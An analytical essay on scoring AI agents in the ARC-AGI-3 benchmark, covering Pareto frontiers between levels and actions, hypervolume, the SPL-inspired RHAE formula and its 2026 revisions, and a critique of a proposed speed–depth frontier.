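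Blind Squirrel can be selected under other rules. The simplest is to limit the number of actions, since Blind Squirrel completed the most levels of any agent that used at most 120,000. Another is to choose the agent whose largest shortfall from an ideal is smallest. The ideal is the best value any agent achieved on each measure, 18 levels and 79 actions, and each missing level counts as 20,000 actions. Blind Squirrel is five levels short, equivalent to 100,000 actions, and used 109,029 actions too many, so the larger figure is its score. GuidedRandomAgent scores 140,000 because it is seven levels short, and StochasticGoose scores 255,885. Blind Squirrel therefore wins under this rule, whereas GuidedRandomAgent wins under a weighted sum that also counts a level as 20,000 actions. The rules differ in whether a very good result on one measure can make up for a poor one on the other.

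### Mixing two agents

The string also has a practical meaning. Suppose a user chooses at random before each run, taking StochasticGoose with a probability of 32% and GuidedRandomAgent otherwise. The average number of actions is then about 109,100, the same as Blind Squirrel's, and the average number of levels is

0.32 × 18 + 0.68 × 11 ≈ 13.2.

This is slightly more than Blind Squirrel's 13. The user can reach any point on the straight line between the two agents by choosing different probabilities. In this sense a mixture dominates Blind Squirrel, although no single agent does.

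The two agents in a mixture should be neighbours on the hull. A mixture of Tomas Engine and StochasticGoose that averages 39,881 actions completes only 3.6 levels on average, while GuidedRandomAgent alone completed 11 levels with the same number of actions.

Kapoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They require the frontier to follow the convex hull, because a user can always run one agent with some probability and another the rest of the time. This requirement excludes a single attempt by GPT-4 from their frontier. It makes sense for someone who has many small problems and cares about the share of correct answers and the total bill.

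The mixture makes less sense for someone with one game to finish, because it never produces its average of 13.2 levels. About two times in three it completes 11 levels, and otherwise it completes 18 and takes 255,964 actions. A user who needs at least 12 levels gets them with Blind Squirrel but only 32% of the time with the mixture, assuming that each agent would repeat its competition result. A user limited to 120,000 actions would exceed that limit 32% of the time with the mixture.

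*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that a user who ranks options by a weighted sum needs only the agents on the hull. So does a user who accepts mixtures, whatever their preferences, as long as they always want more of each measure. Only users who may rank options in some other way and won't accept a mixture need the full frontier. The conclusion about mixtures assumes that users judge them by their average results, which the user with a single game to finish does not.

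In one of the survey's examples, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies two groups of clients, even though it lies under the hull and no fixed pair of mineral prices would favour it. The company may also be able to alternate between the first two sites. In another example, three options yield 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1 and 1 units of two goods. Alternating between the first two gives an average of 1.5 of each, which is better than always taking the third. This requires no randomness, but the user must be able to choose many times and wait for the average. The survey also notes that deciding a patient's treatment by a coin flip may be inappropriate even if the averages look good.

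A straight line between two agents represents mixtures of them only if both axes are linear. A logarithmic axis doesn't change the frontier, because dominance depends only on which of two numbers is larger, but it does change which points lie on a straight line. Action counts in the preview range from 79 to 278,158, so a chart may well use a logarithmic scale for them. A mixture of Tomas Engine and StochasticGoose is far worse than GuidedRandomAgent, but on that scale the line connecting the first two passes above all the other agents, which makes the mixture appear to beat them all.

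### Measuring a whole frontier with one number

Sometimes the comparison is between sets of results, such as those of two models that each have several settings and their own frontier. The most common summary of a set is its hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area of the region that the set dominates, up to a chosen reference point. Without a reference point, the region would have no limit, because an agent with 18 levels in 255,964 actions dominates every result with fewer levels and more actions, however many actions that is.

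Let the reference point be zero levels and R actions. Number the frontier members from the fewest actions to the most, and let the count after the last one be R. The hypervolume is then the sum of

Lₖ × (Aₖ₊₁ − Aₖ)

over all members. For the preview frontier and R = 300,000, it is about 3.63 million. Dividing by R gives a number that is easier to interpret, 12.1 levels. This is what a user would get on average if their budget were equally likely to be anything up to 300,000 actions and they always chose the best listed agent whose total fitted the budget.

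The reference point therefore determines which budgets count, and this can reverse a comparison. Suppose one team had entered Play Zero and GuidedRandomAgent, and another Tomas Engine and StochasticGoose. Dividing by R again:

| Reference point | Play Zero and GuidedRandomAgent | Tomas Engine and StochasticGoose |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 actions | 10.1 levels | 3.5 levels |
| 1,000,000 actions | 10.7 levels | 13.6 levels |

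With the smaller limit, StochasticGoose needs more than most budgets allow. With the larger one, most budgets are large enough, and its seven extra levels decide the comparison, even though neither team's results have changed. The choice of R can decide the winner when each team's frontier is higher at some budgets, as here, but not when one frontier is at least as high as the other at every budget.

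*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives a similar example in which two sets have hypervolumes of 11 and 19 with one reference point, and 96 and 94 with another. It notes that researchers have no agreed way to set the point when the user's preferences are unclear. When they are clear, hypervolume's dependence on the point is useful, because an evaluator can set it at the largest budget anyone would seriously consider. Either way, a hypervolume means little unless the evaluator also reports the reference point.

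Xie and colleagues report a reference point with zero quality and a cost 5% above that of the most expensive option. With a fixed reference point, the hypervolume can also measure how much a user loses by relying on weighted sums. In the preview competition, leaving out Blind Squirrel, the only unsupported member of the frontier, reduces the hypervolume by about 8% with R = 300,000.

### What a frontier leaves open

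After the dominated agents are removed, users still have to choose among the rest. A user with a fixed budget can take the best agent within it, and a user who knows how much a level is worth can use a weighted sum. According to Rudakov and colleagues, the preview competition ranked agents by levels and used actions only to break ties. ARC Prize gave second place to Blind Squirrel, although Fluxonian had the higher score. Each of these rules adds a preference that is not in the data, so people who disagree about the rule may still agree about the frontier.

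A frontier is also less helpful when it contains nearly every agent, which becomes more likely with each added measure. Adding score to levels and actions as a third measure in the preview table makes Fluxonian undominated, because no agent with a higher score used as few actions. Only Explore It Till You Solve It is then off the frontier. Emmerich and Deutz point out that undominated options stay undominated when a measure is added, and other options may become undominated too. The exception is two options with identical results, because the new measure can rank one above the other.

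The sort-and-scan procedure can be used to estimate the size of the frontier. Suppose the measures are unrelated and there are no ties. The agent in tenth place by actions has a one in ten chance of having completed more levels than the nine before it, and in general the agent in place i has a chance of 1/i. For 100 agents, these chances add up to about 5, which is the expected number of agents on a frontier with two measures. With three measures the expected number is about 14, with four it is 28, and with five it is 44. The frontier is usually larger when measures conflict, as progress and total actions do. In the preview, five of the seven agents were on the frontier, while unrelated measures would put between two and three there on average.

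An evaluator can avoid this by combining several measures into one before drawing the frontier, but choosing how to combine them also involves value judgements. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on ten games, including chess, poker and a bargaining game, and plots playing strength against cost. Because some games cost far more per turn than others, it divides a model's cost in each game by the average for that game and takes the geometric mean of the ten ratios. A model that costs twice the average in one game and half the average in another then counts as average, whereas an ordinary mean of the ratios would make it 25% more expensive than average. Both methods are defensible, and they can put different models on the frontier.

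Even a single measure, such as cost, can be calculated in more than one way. Kapoor and colleagues describe a chart in which the developer Mistral used the number of active parameters, those a model uses to process each piece of text, as a stand-in for cost. On the chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues warn that comparisons on several measures stop being useful if each developer picks the measure that favors its own model.

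The "Pareto optimal" label that *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives some agents can also look more definite than it is. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that 27 of 35 steps along such frontiers were too small to distinguish statistically.

A frontier covers only the agents that somebody tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that several complicated coding agents were considered state of the art partly because nobody had compared them with simple alternatives. When a program failed the example tests, one of their baselines reran GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best complicated agent, and an agent called LATS cost more than 50 times as much as the baseline.

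The preview frontier has similar gaps. After the competition, Rudakov and colleagues ran a player that pressed buttons at random on the same three hidden games, with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. It typically completed six levels. None of the listed agents completed that many in 12,000 actions or fewer, so the random player would have been on the frontier. Their own agent, with its bug fixed, completed ten levels under the same limit. GuidedRandomAgent used almost 28,000 more actions than the repaired agent to complete one more level, so its eleven levels in 39,881 actions are a less efficient result than they appear in the published table.

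## How one score combines completion and efficiency

A Pareto frontier leaves users to choose among the undominated agents. Leaderboard designers usually make that choice for everyone by deciding how many extra actions an extra level is worth. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 took the basic idea for their score from robot navigation, where researchers had been combining completion and efficiency in one number since 2018.

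### Success weighted by Path Length

A navigation agent starts somewhere in a building and has to reach a certain point, or an object such as a refrigerator. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a measure that covers both whether the agent arrives and how direct its route is. They called it SPL, for Success weighted by Path Length. Over N attempts, it is

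(1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took.

Suppose the shortest route is always 10 metres. An agent that takes this route in half of its attempts and fails in the rest has an SPL of 0.5. An agent that always arrives but walks 20 metres each time also has an SPL of 0.5. An agent that arrives in half of its attempts and walks 20 metres each time has an SPL of 0.25.

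The formula compares the agent's path with the one someone with a map would take. In an unfamiliar building, the agent has to search for the way, and every metre of searching lowers its score. Anderson and colleagues therefore call the measure "stringent" and consider 0.5 a good result in a complex new building. They recommend reporting other figures alongside it, such as the final distance from the goal and the number of collisions. If the agent may explore before the test, they suggest measuring its navigation after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres of exploration, so that the results of different agents can form a Pareto front.

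Two years later, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed the known weaknesses of SPL. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the goal area scores zero, the same as one that never moves. An agent that takes nearly the same route every time, but sometimes stops just inside the area and sometimes just outside, gets very different scores. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, so the agent can look all around before each move without penalty. A detour also lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one, because it is a larger share of the total.

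Distance can also be the wrong measure of efficiency. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) replaces the two lengths in the formula with times, because a robot that can drive in curves is often faster on a slightly longer route that doesn't require it to stop and turn. On a real robot, the paper's curve-driving agent was 35% faster than one with the same top speeds that had to stop for every turn.

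An efficiency score has a more basic problem if it rewards the agent for saving the wrong thing. In *Stay on the Path* (2019), the agent must follow spoken-style directions along a winding route. SPL gives a perfect 1.0 to an agent that ignores the directions and heads straight for the goal, and 0.17 to one that follows them much more closely. The study's own measure, which compares the agent's route with the described one, gives them 0.23 and 0.87.

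### How ARC Prize calculates RHAE

*ARC-AGI-3* names SPL as the inspiration for its own score, RHAE. RHAE counts actions instead of metres and replaces the shortest route with the human baseline. The people who set the baseline were also new to the game and needed actions to learn it, so an agent can explore as much as a typical successful player did without losing credit.

The calculation begins with a single level. If the human baseline is h actions and the agent needed a, the level score is

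(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15. An agent that matches the baseline gets 100%, one that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A level the agent doesn't finish counts as zero.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. RHAE is the unweighted average of the game scores.

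Take a game with five levels, which have a total weight of 15. An agent completes four of them.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 115% (123% before the cap) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 44% | 1.78 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.33, so the game score is 7.33/15, or 48.9%. The limit for four levels is 10/15, or 66.7%. It doesn't lower this score, but it would have if the agent had beaten the baseline on average over the four levels. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that uses the same formula, explains that extra efficiency on one level can make up for inefficiency on another, but never for an unsolved level.

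The Foundation gives a reason for each part of the score. It scores levels separately because they differ in length and to show where an agent is weak. A single action budget for the whole game would also let an agent waste actions on one level after saving them on another. Later levels count for more because early ones are easy and an agent may get through them by chance. The cap limits the effect of accidents and exploits. If people need 20 actions and an agent finds a trick that takes two, the ratio is 10, and without a cap that one level would outweigh the rest of the game.

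The report illustrates the weights with five levels, although its games have at least six. The last level makes up 29% of the score in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level game. The first half of the levels makes up 27% to 29% in both, so an agent that completes the first half of every game perfectly and then stops scores below 30%.

RHAE also shares some of SPL's weaknesses. One extra action reduces the level score to 69% when the baseline is five actions, but only to 96% when it is 50. RHAE reduces this effect by giving the short first levels little weight. Agents get some credit for partial progress by completing levels, but within a level, an agent that was one move from the end gets the same zero as one that understood nothing. RHAE also doesn't penalize thinking, just as SPL doesn't penalize turning on the spot.

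### Two readings of the cap

The published descriptions of the cap don't agree. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could earn up to 1.3225. The text beside the formula gives the range of a level score as 0% to 115%. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also gives 1.15 as the most an agent can receive.

Researchers who use the benchmark apply the cap after squaring. *OPINE-World* (2026) states that the official scorecards are calculated this way. *VISTA* (2026), which reports using the official scorer, gives the same formula, as do *Schema* and *Workspace Optimization* (2026). The Foundation therefore probably just put the exponent outside the wrong bracket in its formula.

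The two readings differ in how much a good result on one level can make up for a bad result on another. Suppose an agent earns the maximum score on each of the first four levels of a five-level game. It can still get 100% for the game while using up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level if the maximum is 1.15, or up to 68% more if the maximum is 1.3225.

An agent reaches the 1.15 cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Further savings don't raise the score, so an agent that needs half as many actions as people gets the same score as one that needs 90% as many. *VISTA* reports total actions beside RHAE to separate runs with the same score, and *Witness* also reports scores without the caps. Differences hidden by the cap mattered little while the best models scored below 1%, but they matter now that GPT-6.2 has reached 100%.

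### Different results with the same score

An agent that completes k levels of an n-level game, and needs r times the baseline on each, scores

k(k + 1) / (n(n + 1)) × 1/r²

as long as r is at least 1. The first factor rewards completion and the second efficiency, and many combinations of the two give the same number. Suppose people need 100 actions on each of five levels. All three of these agents score 40%:

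| Levels completed | Actions per completed level | Share of the weight | Level score | Actions on completed levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 40% | 100% | 300 |
| 4 | 129 | 67% | 60% | 516 |
| 5 | 158 | 100% | 40% | 790 |

Going by the last column, no agent dominates another, because each additional level takes more actions. The agents have equal scores, but a user who needs the game finished will want the third agent, and one who needs only the first three levels will want the first.

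If the first two agents keep trying on the level they can't solve, ARC Prize stops each one when it has used five times the human baseline for that level, which here is 500 actions. Their totals are then 800 and 1,016 actions. The third agent now dominates both, since it finished the whole game in 790. All three still score 40%, because actions on an unfinished level don't count toward the score.

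The same thing can happen in real runs. *Workspace Optimization* describes DreamTeam, a group of language-model agents that played the 25 public games twice. It scored 38.06% with 9,789 actions in the first run. In the second, it used about a quarter more actions (12,391) and scored nearly the same, 38.67%, although the researchers stopped that run while 18 games were still in progress.

Averaging over games can hide even larger differences. Seven games ended in both runs, and DreamTeam's average score on them changed by only 0.2 points. But its score on one game rose from 47.62% to 88.62%, and on another it fell from 93.96% to 47.97%. The 47.62% is 10/21, the maximum score for completing four of six levels, so DreamTeam lost points in that run only because it didn't finish the game. A reader couldn't tell this from the overall average.

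### What the square changes

SPL uses the plain ratio, as ARC-AGI-3 did at first. According to the change log of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit*, the software for running the games, version 0.9.3 added the square and the level weights on March 9, 2026, the month of the benchmark's release. Squaring the ratio reduced a level score of 0.5 to 0.25.

The Foundation argues that a linear rule is too generous. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which makes it hard to tell nearly human performance from much worse performance. Both rules rank agents in the same order on a single level, so squaring can change the order only when scores are averaged over levels or games.

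Consider three agents in a five-level game:

| Agent | Linear rule | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels at the human baseline | 40% | 40% |
| Four levels at 1.5 times the baseline | 44% | 30% |
| Five levels at twice the baseline | 50% | 25% |

The agent that finishes the game ranks first under the linear rule but last under the square, which reverses the whole order. The five-level agent falls behind the three-level one once the exponent exceeds about 1.32, and the reversal is complete above about 1.41. The Foundation's argument supports an exponent greater than 1, but it doesn't justify choosing 2 over 1.3, and those two exponents would produce different winners here.

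Squaring also favours uneven agents. Suppose one agent finishes two games, matching the baseline on every level of the first and using five times the baseline on every level of the second. Another finishes both using 1.67 times the baseline on every level. The linear rule gives both agents an average of 60%, while squaring gives the uneven agent 52% and the steady one 36%. An evaluator may want this, if they think learning one game as quickly as a person is more impressive than learning two rather slowly. But this is a further preference, which the Foundation doesn't mention among its reasons.

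### The stop at five times the human baseline

Testing a frontier model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the Foundation ends a run when the agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. It calls the effect on scores "negligible" because of the square. An agent that finishes a level with exactly five times the baseline earns 4% for it, so anyone who needs longer loses less than 4% of that level's credit. (The Foundation's own example of an agent that takes 100 actions where people take ten, and so earns 1%, can't occur in such a test, because the run would end after 50.)

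The calculation is correct for the level where the agent stops. However, the levels come in order, so the agent also loses any chance to play the later ones. Suppose the baseline on level 1 of a five-level game is ten actions. An agent tries out everything it can find and finishes on its 50th action, then plays the other four levels at the human baseline. It scores

(1 × 0.04 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 ≈ 93.6%.

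If it had needed a 51st action on level 1, it would have scored zero.

This agent explores early, on the level that counts least, as the weights encourage. The stop limits that strategy, most tightly on short levels. How often this matters depends on whether slow starters improve. If an agent that needs more than five times the baseline on one level would be just as slow on the next, the Foundation is right and little is lost. But a stopped run can't show whether the agent would have improved.

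### The first baseline and the April 2026 revision

The rules were harsher at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the second-best of about ten first-time players set the baseline, and that the score for each level was capped at 100%. The Foundation excluded the best player as a possible outlier but still wanted the baseline to reflect competent play.

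Critics objected that the second-best result is not what most readers understand by human performance. If five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 90 actions, the baseline is 25, and the person in the middle, with 40, scores 39%. Because ARC Prize chose the second-best result separately for each level, even a very good player would struggle to match the baseline throughout a game. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken lowered scores further, so an agent that took 30% more actions than the baseline lost 41% of the credit.

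ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) announced on April 14 that the baseline was now the median action count among players who completed the level, and that the cap had risen to 1.15. In the example, the baseline is now 40 actions, so an agent that needs 50 scores 64% instead of 25%.

ARC Prize based the changes on nearly a million scorecards users had submitted for the public games. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without the information they needed, and a wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to achieve. With such a tight baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate the score. ARC Prize also saw that players could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score less than 100%, because the old cap prevented their better levels from making up for the bad one.

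The new baseline doesn't help on levels that only two or three people completed. The median rule takes the slower of two people or the middle one of three, and either way that is the second-best player, whom the old rule also chose. In five of the 25 public games, this happens on the last level, which carries the most weight.

Under the revised rules, a score of 100% means that an agent completed every level and was efficient enough on average in each game. The agent can be slower than the baseline on one level and make up for it on others. ARC Prize also writes that a score of 100% means that the AI matched or beat the median human on every level, which would have been true with a cap of 100%, but isn't necessarily true under the revised rules.

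According to ARC Prize, the revision raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is a small change for a person who scores 60%, but it is more than any frontier model scored at launch. The Decoder lists launch scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and zero for Grok-4.20. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* puts Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%, followed by Gemini at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok at 0.10%.

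The new rules can't fully explain these differences. For the same run of the same games, a slower baseline and a higher cap can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, but GPT-5.4's score went down. Something else must have changed, such as the runs or the games. At this level, the order of the models is very weak evidence of which one is better.

ARC Prize replaced fifteen of the public games on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* finds that the combined baseline for those games rose 11%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions. One game's baseline rose 62% and another's fell 36%. The paper interprets the totals as a sign of how the games changed, although some of the increase may come from the new way of choosing the baseline. It concludes that comparing results from before and after April 14 mixes differences in agent quality, game content and scoring rules, so it records the exact version of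 each game it uses.

### Objections that remain

*momom2's shortform*, a series of forum posts, calls the revised baseline "very noisy" because it is close to the best possible play on some levels and far from it on others. An agent's score then depends partly on which players happened to be in the test centre. This concern is reasonable, since each game has only about ten players and often only a handful reach the last level. Taking the median reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

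momom2 also objects that the square punishes agents below the human level "for no reason", and that the score is most informative close to that level. The Foundation did give a reason, as described above. The second point is largely correct. An agent that goes from 1.25 times the baseline to matching it gains 36 points on a level. One that goes from five times the baseline to four times, which is the same relative improvement, gains 2.25 points. The ratio between the scores is the same in both cases, so a chart with a logarithmic scale would show the two improvements as equal. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, a weak agent can improve a lot and hardly seem to move.

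Nor does 100% describe an average person. momom2 estimates from the published charts that people score between 40% and 80% on average. The list of levels that ARC Prize's players completed allows a rough check. Exactly ten people played five of the public games. If each of them had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average scores would have been:

| Game | People who finished | Highest possible average score |
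|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| ar25 | 5 of 10 | 74% |
| vc33 | 6 of 10 | 71% |
| ft09 | 4 of 10 | 46% |
| ka59 | 3 of 10 | 44% |

The average over the five games is 67%. The true figure must be lower, because some players needed more actions than the baseline, and nobody can exceed the limit for the levels they completed. momom2's range is therefore plausible, although some players gave up with time left. An agent that scores 70% may already outperform the average participant.

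### What happened to search-heavy agents

One aim of the scoring rules was to make brute force unattractive. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview by searching for actions that changed the picture, is a good test. In an interview with the podcast MLST, its developer Dries Smit, of Tufa Labs, discussed why this approach did so well in the preview and failed later. The episode's summary says that it "collapsed" when the organisers added action-efficiency scoring and unseen games. (Tufa Labs sponsors the podcast.)

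That can't be the whole explanation, because the preview already compared actions with a human baseline and ranked agents on hidden games. The difference is how severely the score penalizes inefficiency. The preview results don't include StochasticGoose's actions on each level, so only a rough estimate of the effect is possible. If the three hidden games had nine equally weighted levels each and the score was linear, the agent's preview score of 12.58% means an average ratio of 0.19 on the 18 levels it completed. That is about 5.3 times the human action count if it was equally slow on all of them.

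Squaring the ratio reduces the score from 12.58% to about 2.4%. If the agent completed the first six levels of each game, the level weights reduce it further, to about 1.7%. With the stop at five times the human baseline, the agent would not have finished the first level of any game, so it would have scored zero. These figures assume the agent is equally slow on every level. If StochasticGoose was close to the human baseline on a few levels and far slower on the others, it would have kept more of its score.

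The games also became harder to search. The Foundation required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It also ran a test that levels after the first passed only if a million random actions failed to beat them. StochasticGoose searched better than random play, but it still relied on trying many things. Both the launch rules and the new games put it at a disadvantage, and because they were introduced together, its lower score doesn't show how much each contributed to the decline.

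## A proposal that ties the ARC-AGI-3 score to a speed–depth frontier

RHAE penalizes wasted actions, and an agent that understands a game usually wastes fewer of them. The score could therefore be read as a measure of how well the agent balanced learning against finishing. *Explore Before You Solve* (Keong Han Liew, May 2026) makes this reading explicit. It argues that there is a Pareto frontier between speed and depth of exploration, and that RHAE in effect penalizes agents for leaving it. If that were right, one number would show what otherwise takes a chart with two axes.

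### What Liew proposes

Liew defines two quantities:

Speed = the expected value of 1 / (number of actions)

Depth = the expected value of (entropy removed) / (number of exploratory actions)

Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about the hidden rules. If two rules are equally likely, the entropy is one bit, or about 0.69 in nats, the unit Liew uses. It falls to zero when the agent finds out which rule is true. Liew's capitalized Depth is a rate of learning, whereas depth of exploration is an amount. An agent that makes one informative probe and stops can therefore have the same Depth as one that continues until it knows everything about the rules.

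The main claim, Proposition 1, assumes that the frontier between Speed and Depth is a convex curve, an assumption Liew labels A1. Given A1, Liew concludes that the square in RHAE acts as a second-order penalty for leaving the frontier. Such a penalty grows with the square of the deviation, so an agent twice as far from the frontier is penalized four times as much, and tiny deviations are barely penalized.

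Liew relates the human baseline to the frontier by hypothesizing that people play close to the frontier. The support comes from cognitive science studies in which people explored before committing to a rule and chose informative tests. Liew claims only that people come close enough to make the baseline a defensible yardstick. However, about half of the players who completed a level did at least as well as the baseline, so a newcomer can beat it.

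Liew also built an agent on these ideas, AERA (Adaptive Epistemic Reasoning Agent). It explores for a limited number of actions, verifies its hypothesis about the game, then plans and carries out a solution. AERA is meant to stop exploring once its uncertainty is low enough, but it judges uncertainty by the length of the text the language model writes in a field marked "uncertain", which Liew admits is a rough behavioural sign. One later experiment used the model's uncertainty about its next word, which isn't uncertainty about the game either. No experiment in the paper measures Depth.

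### A score without a Depth term

For each level, RHAE divides the human baseline by the number of actions the agent takes and squares the ratio. What the agent has learned affects the result only if it changes that number.

In the six-switch example, suppose the human baseline is nine presses, the number the hasty player needed. A third player is just as hasty but happens to try both dead switches instead of "left", and also finishes in nine presses.

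| Player | Presses | Switches identified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 13 | 6 | 48% |
| Hasty | 9 | 3 | 100% |
| Hasty, tries both dead switches | 9 | 4 | 100% |

The third player dominates the second, having learned more in the same number of presses, but both get 100%. The careful player knows the most, so nobody dominates that player, who still loses half the credit. The score can therefore give full credit to a player who is off the frontier between speed and depth of exploration while penalizing one who is on it.

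The objection is weaker over a whole game, because knowledge gained early can save actions later. But that knowledge raises the RHAE score only if later levels require it.

### How quickly the score falls

The loss near the baseline isn't second-order. If an agent uses a fraction x more actions than the baseline, its level score is

(1 / (1 + x))² ≈ 1 − 2x

for small x. An agent that uses 1% more actions loses about 2%, and one that uses 2% more loses about 4%. Doubling the excess doubles the loss. Under the plain ratio the losses would be about 1% and 2%, so squaring makes the slope steeper without changing its character.

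Liew reaches the same result in an appendix, where the loss is approximately 2c₁d/A\*. Here d is the shortfall in Depth, A\* is the lowest average number of actions, and c₁ is the number of actions saved per nat of Depth. Liew notes that this loss is linear in d and attributes the quadratic structure to the formula for RHAE. The frontier is therefore not needed to explain that structure.

A second-order loss can also come from the game itself. Suppose a game has a best amount of exploration, at which an agent needs 20 actions on average. One probe too many or too few raises the average to 20.2, and an error of two probes raises it to 20.8. The squared score then falls by 2.0% and 7.5%, nearly four times as much for twice the error. The plain ratio shows the same pattern, falling by 1.0% and 3.8%. Any smooth score would show it, because the action count is flat around its minimum. The pattern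 therefore can't explain the exponent, which the Foundation chose for a much simpler reason, to separate nearly human play from wasteful play.

### The two-rule environment

The appendix proves A1 for a small environment. One of two equally likely rules is true, and a single exploratory action reveals which. An agent with the right rule needs k more actions to finish. An agent that guesses wrong uses M actions and runs out of time. Liew gives k = 5 and M = 100 as an example.

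| | Explores first | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average actions | 6 | 52.5 |
| Speed, as 1 divided by the average | 0.167 | 0.019 |
| Speed, as the average of 1/actions | 0.167 | 0.105 |
| Entropy removed before committing | 0.69 nats | 0 |

The explorer is better on every row, so there is no trade-off. Liew draws a curve through all the agents that explore with some probability p and guess otherwise, and calls it the Pareto frontier. Along this curve Speed and Depth rise together, so the agent that always explores dominates all the others. The real frontier is therefore a single point, whether or not the curve is convex.

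Liew extends the proof to a wider class of environments, in which every exploratory action brings the same expected information and the chance of holding the right rule rises linearly with that information. The proof also assumes M is large enough that exploring always reduces the total number of actions, which again removes the conflict between speed and depth. The class excludes cases where an agent has to choose between them, such as the eight-rule puzzle when a mistake wastes only four actions. That puzzle also fails the linearity condition, because each probe raises the chance of a correct bet by more than the one before.

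In the main text, Speed is the average of 1/actions, but in the proof it is 1 divided by the average number of actions. The guesser has 63% of the explorer's Speed by the first definition and 11% by the second. Under the first definition, Speed also rises linearly with p, so the curve lacks the strict convexity that Liew proves using the second.

The definition of Depth also changes. The text divides the entropy removed by the number of exploratory actions, while the proof divides it by the number of attempts. Liew says the two versions differ by a constant factor p and that the proof works with either. But p is the probability of exploring, which varies along the curve. Counted per exploratory action, Depth is 0.69 nats for every agent that ever explores, so there is no speed–depth curve.

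Liew's explanation of the convexity also contradicts the equation. Liew says that each additional unit of Depth adds less Speed because the agent already has good beliefs, but in the equation each unit adds more than the last. Exploring half the time raises an agent's Speed from 0.019 to 0.034, and always exploring raises it to 0.167.

### When guessing scores higher

Liew calculates RHAE from an agent's average number of actions. ARC Prize scores the actions the agent took in each game, so an agent's expected score is an average of scores. The two calculations can give very different scores when an agent's results vary.

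Suppose that execution takes one action and that an explorer needs two, which is also the human baseline. The explorer always scores 100%. Without a cap, the guesser scores (2/1)² = 4, or 400%, in the half of its attempts that finish in one action, and almost zero in the rest. It averages about 200%, twice the explorer's score, even though it commits without having learned anything and, with M = 100, uses 50.5 actions on average. Liew's method would give the guesser a score of 0.16%.

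The cap restores the right order, with the explorer ahead of the guesser, under either reading of the rule. If the limit of 1.15 applies to the ratio before squaring, as in Liew's calculations, the guesser's average falls to 66%. If it applies to the level score, which is probably the official rule, the average falls to 58%. Squaring did not help produce this order. Under the plain ratio, the two agents would have scored about the same.

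This is an extreme case, because an uncapped square favours the guesser in this environment only when execution takes one or two actions. But the two calculations still differ when execution is longer. With k = 5 and a baseline of six, the guesser averages 58% when the cap applies to the level score and 1.3% under Liew's formula.

### AERA's results

Most of Liew's experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The first experiments covered five public games, with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5 exploratory actions. AERA scored zero without exploration, 0.529 with one or five actions, and less with three.

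The score of zero without exploration is weak evidence that exploring helps. AERA's planning phase doesn't act without a hypothesis, and this version had none because it hadn't explored, so it never played. With a model three times as large, AERA could plan without exploring and solved one of the five games. When Liew allowed the larger model one exploratory action, it solved none. Liew guesses that the smaller model chooses its first action more haphazardly and so wins by chance more often.

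The later experiments covered all 25 public games.

| Agent | Games solved | RHAE as Liew reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Random play, 200 actions per game | 0 | 0 |
| AERA without exploration | 0 | 0 |
| AERA, one or five exploratory actions | 4 | 0.212 |
| AERA, one exploratory action, eight runs | 1 to 4 | 0.053 to 0.212 |
| ReAct, 50 actions per game | 8 | 0.388 |

Budgets of one and five exploratory actions gave the same score, though one of the solved games differed. In three more runs, the budget was three to five actions per game, depending on the human baseline, and the agent solved three, five and three games. Liew takes the higher average of these runs as support for Proposition 1. That average is about half a game above the average of the eight runs with one exploratory action, and those eight runs differ among themselves by up to three games. An agent in a hidden game also wouldn't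 normally know the human baseline, so it couldn't set its budget this way.

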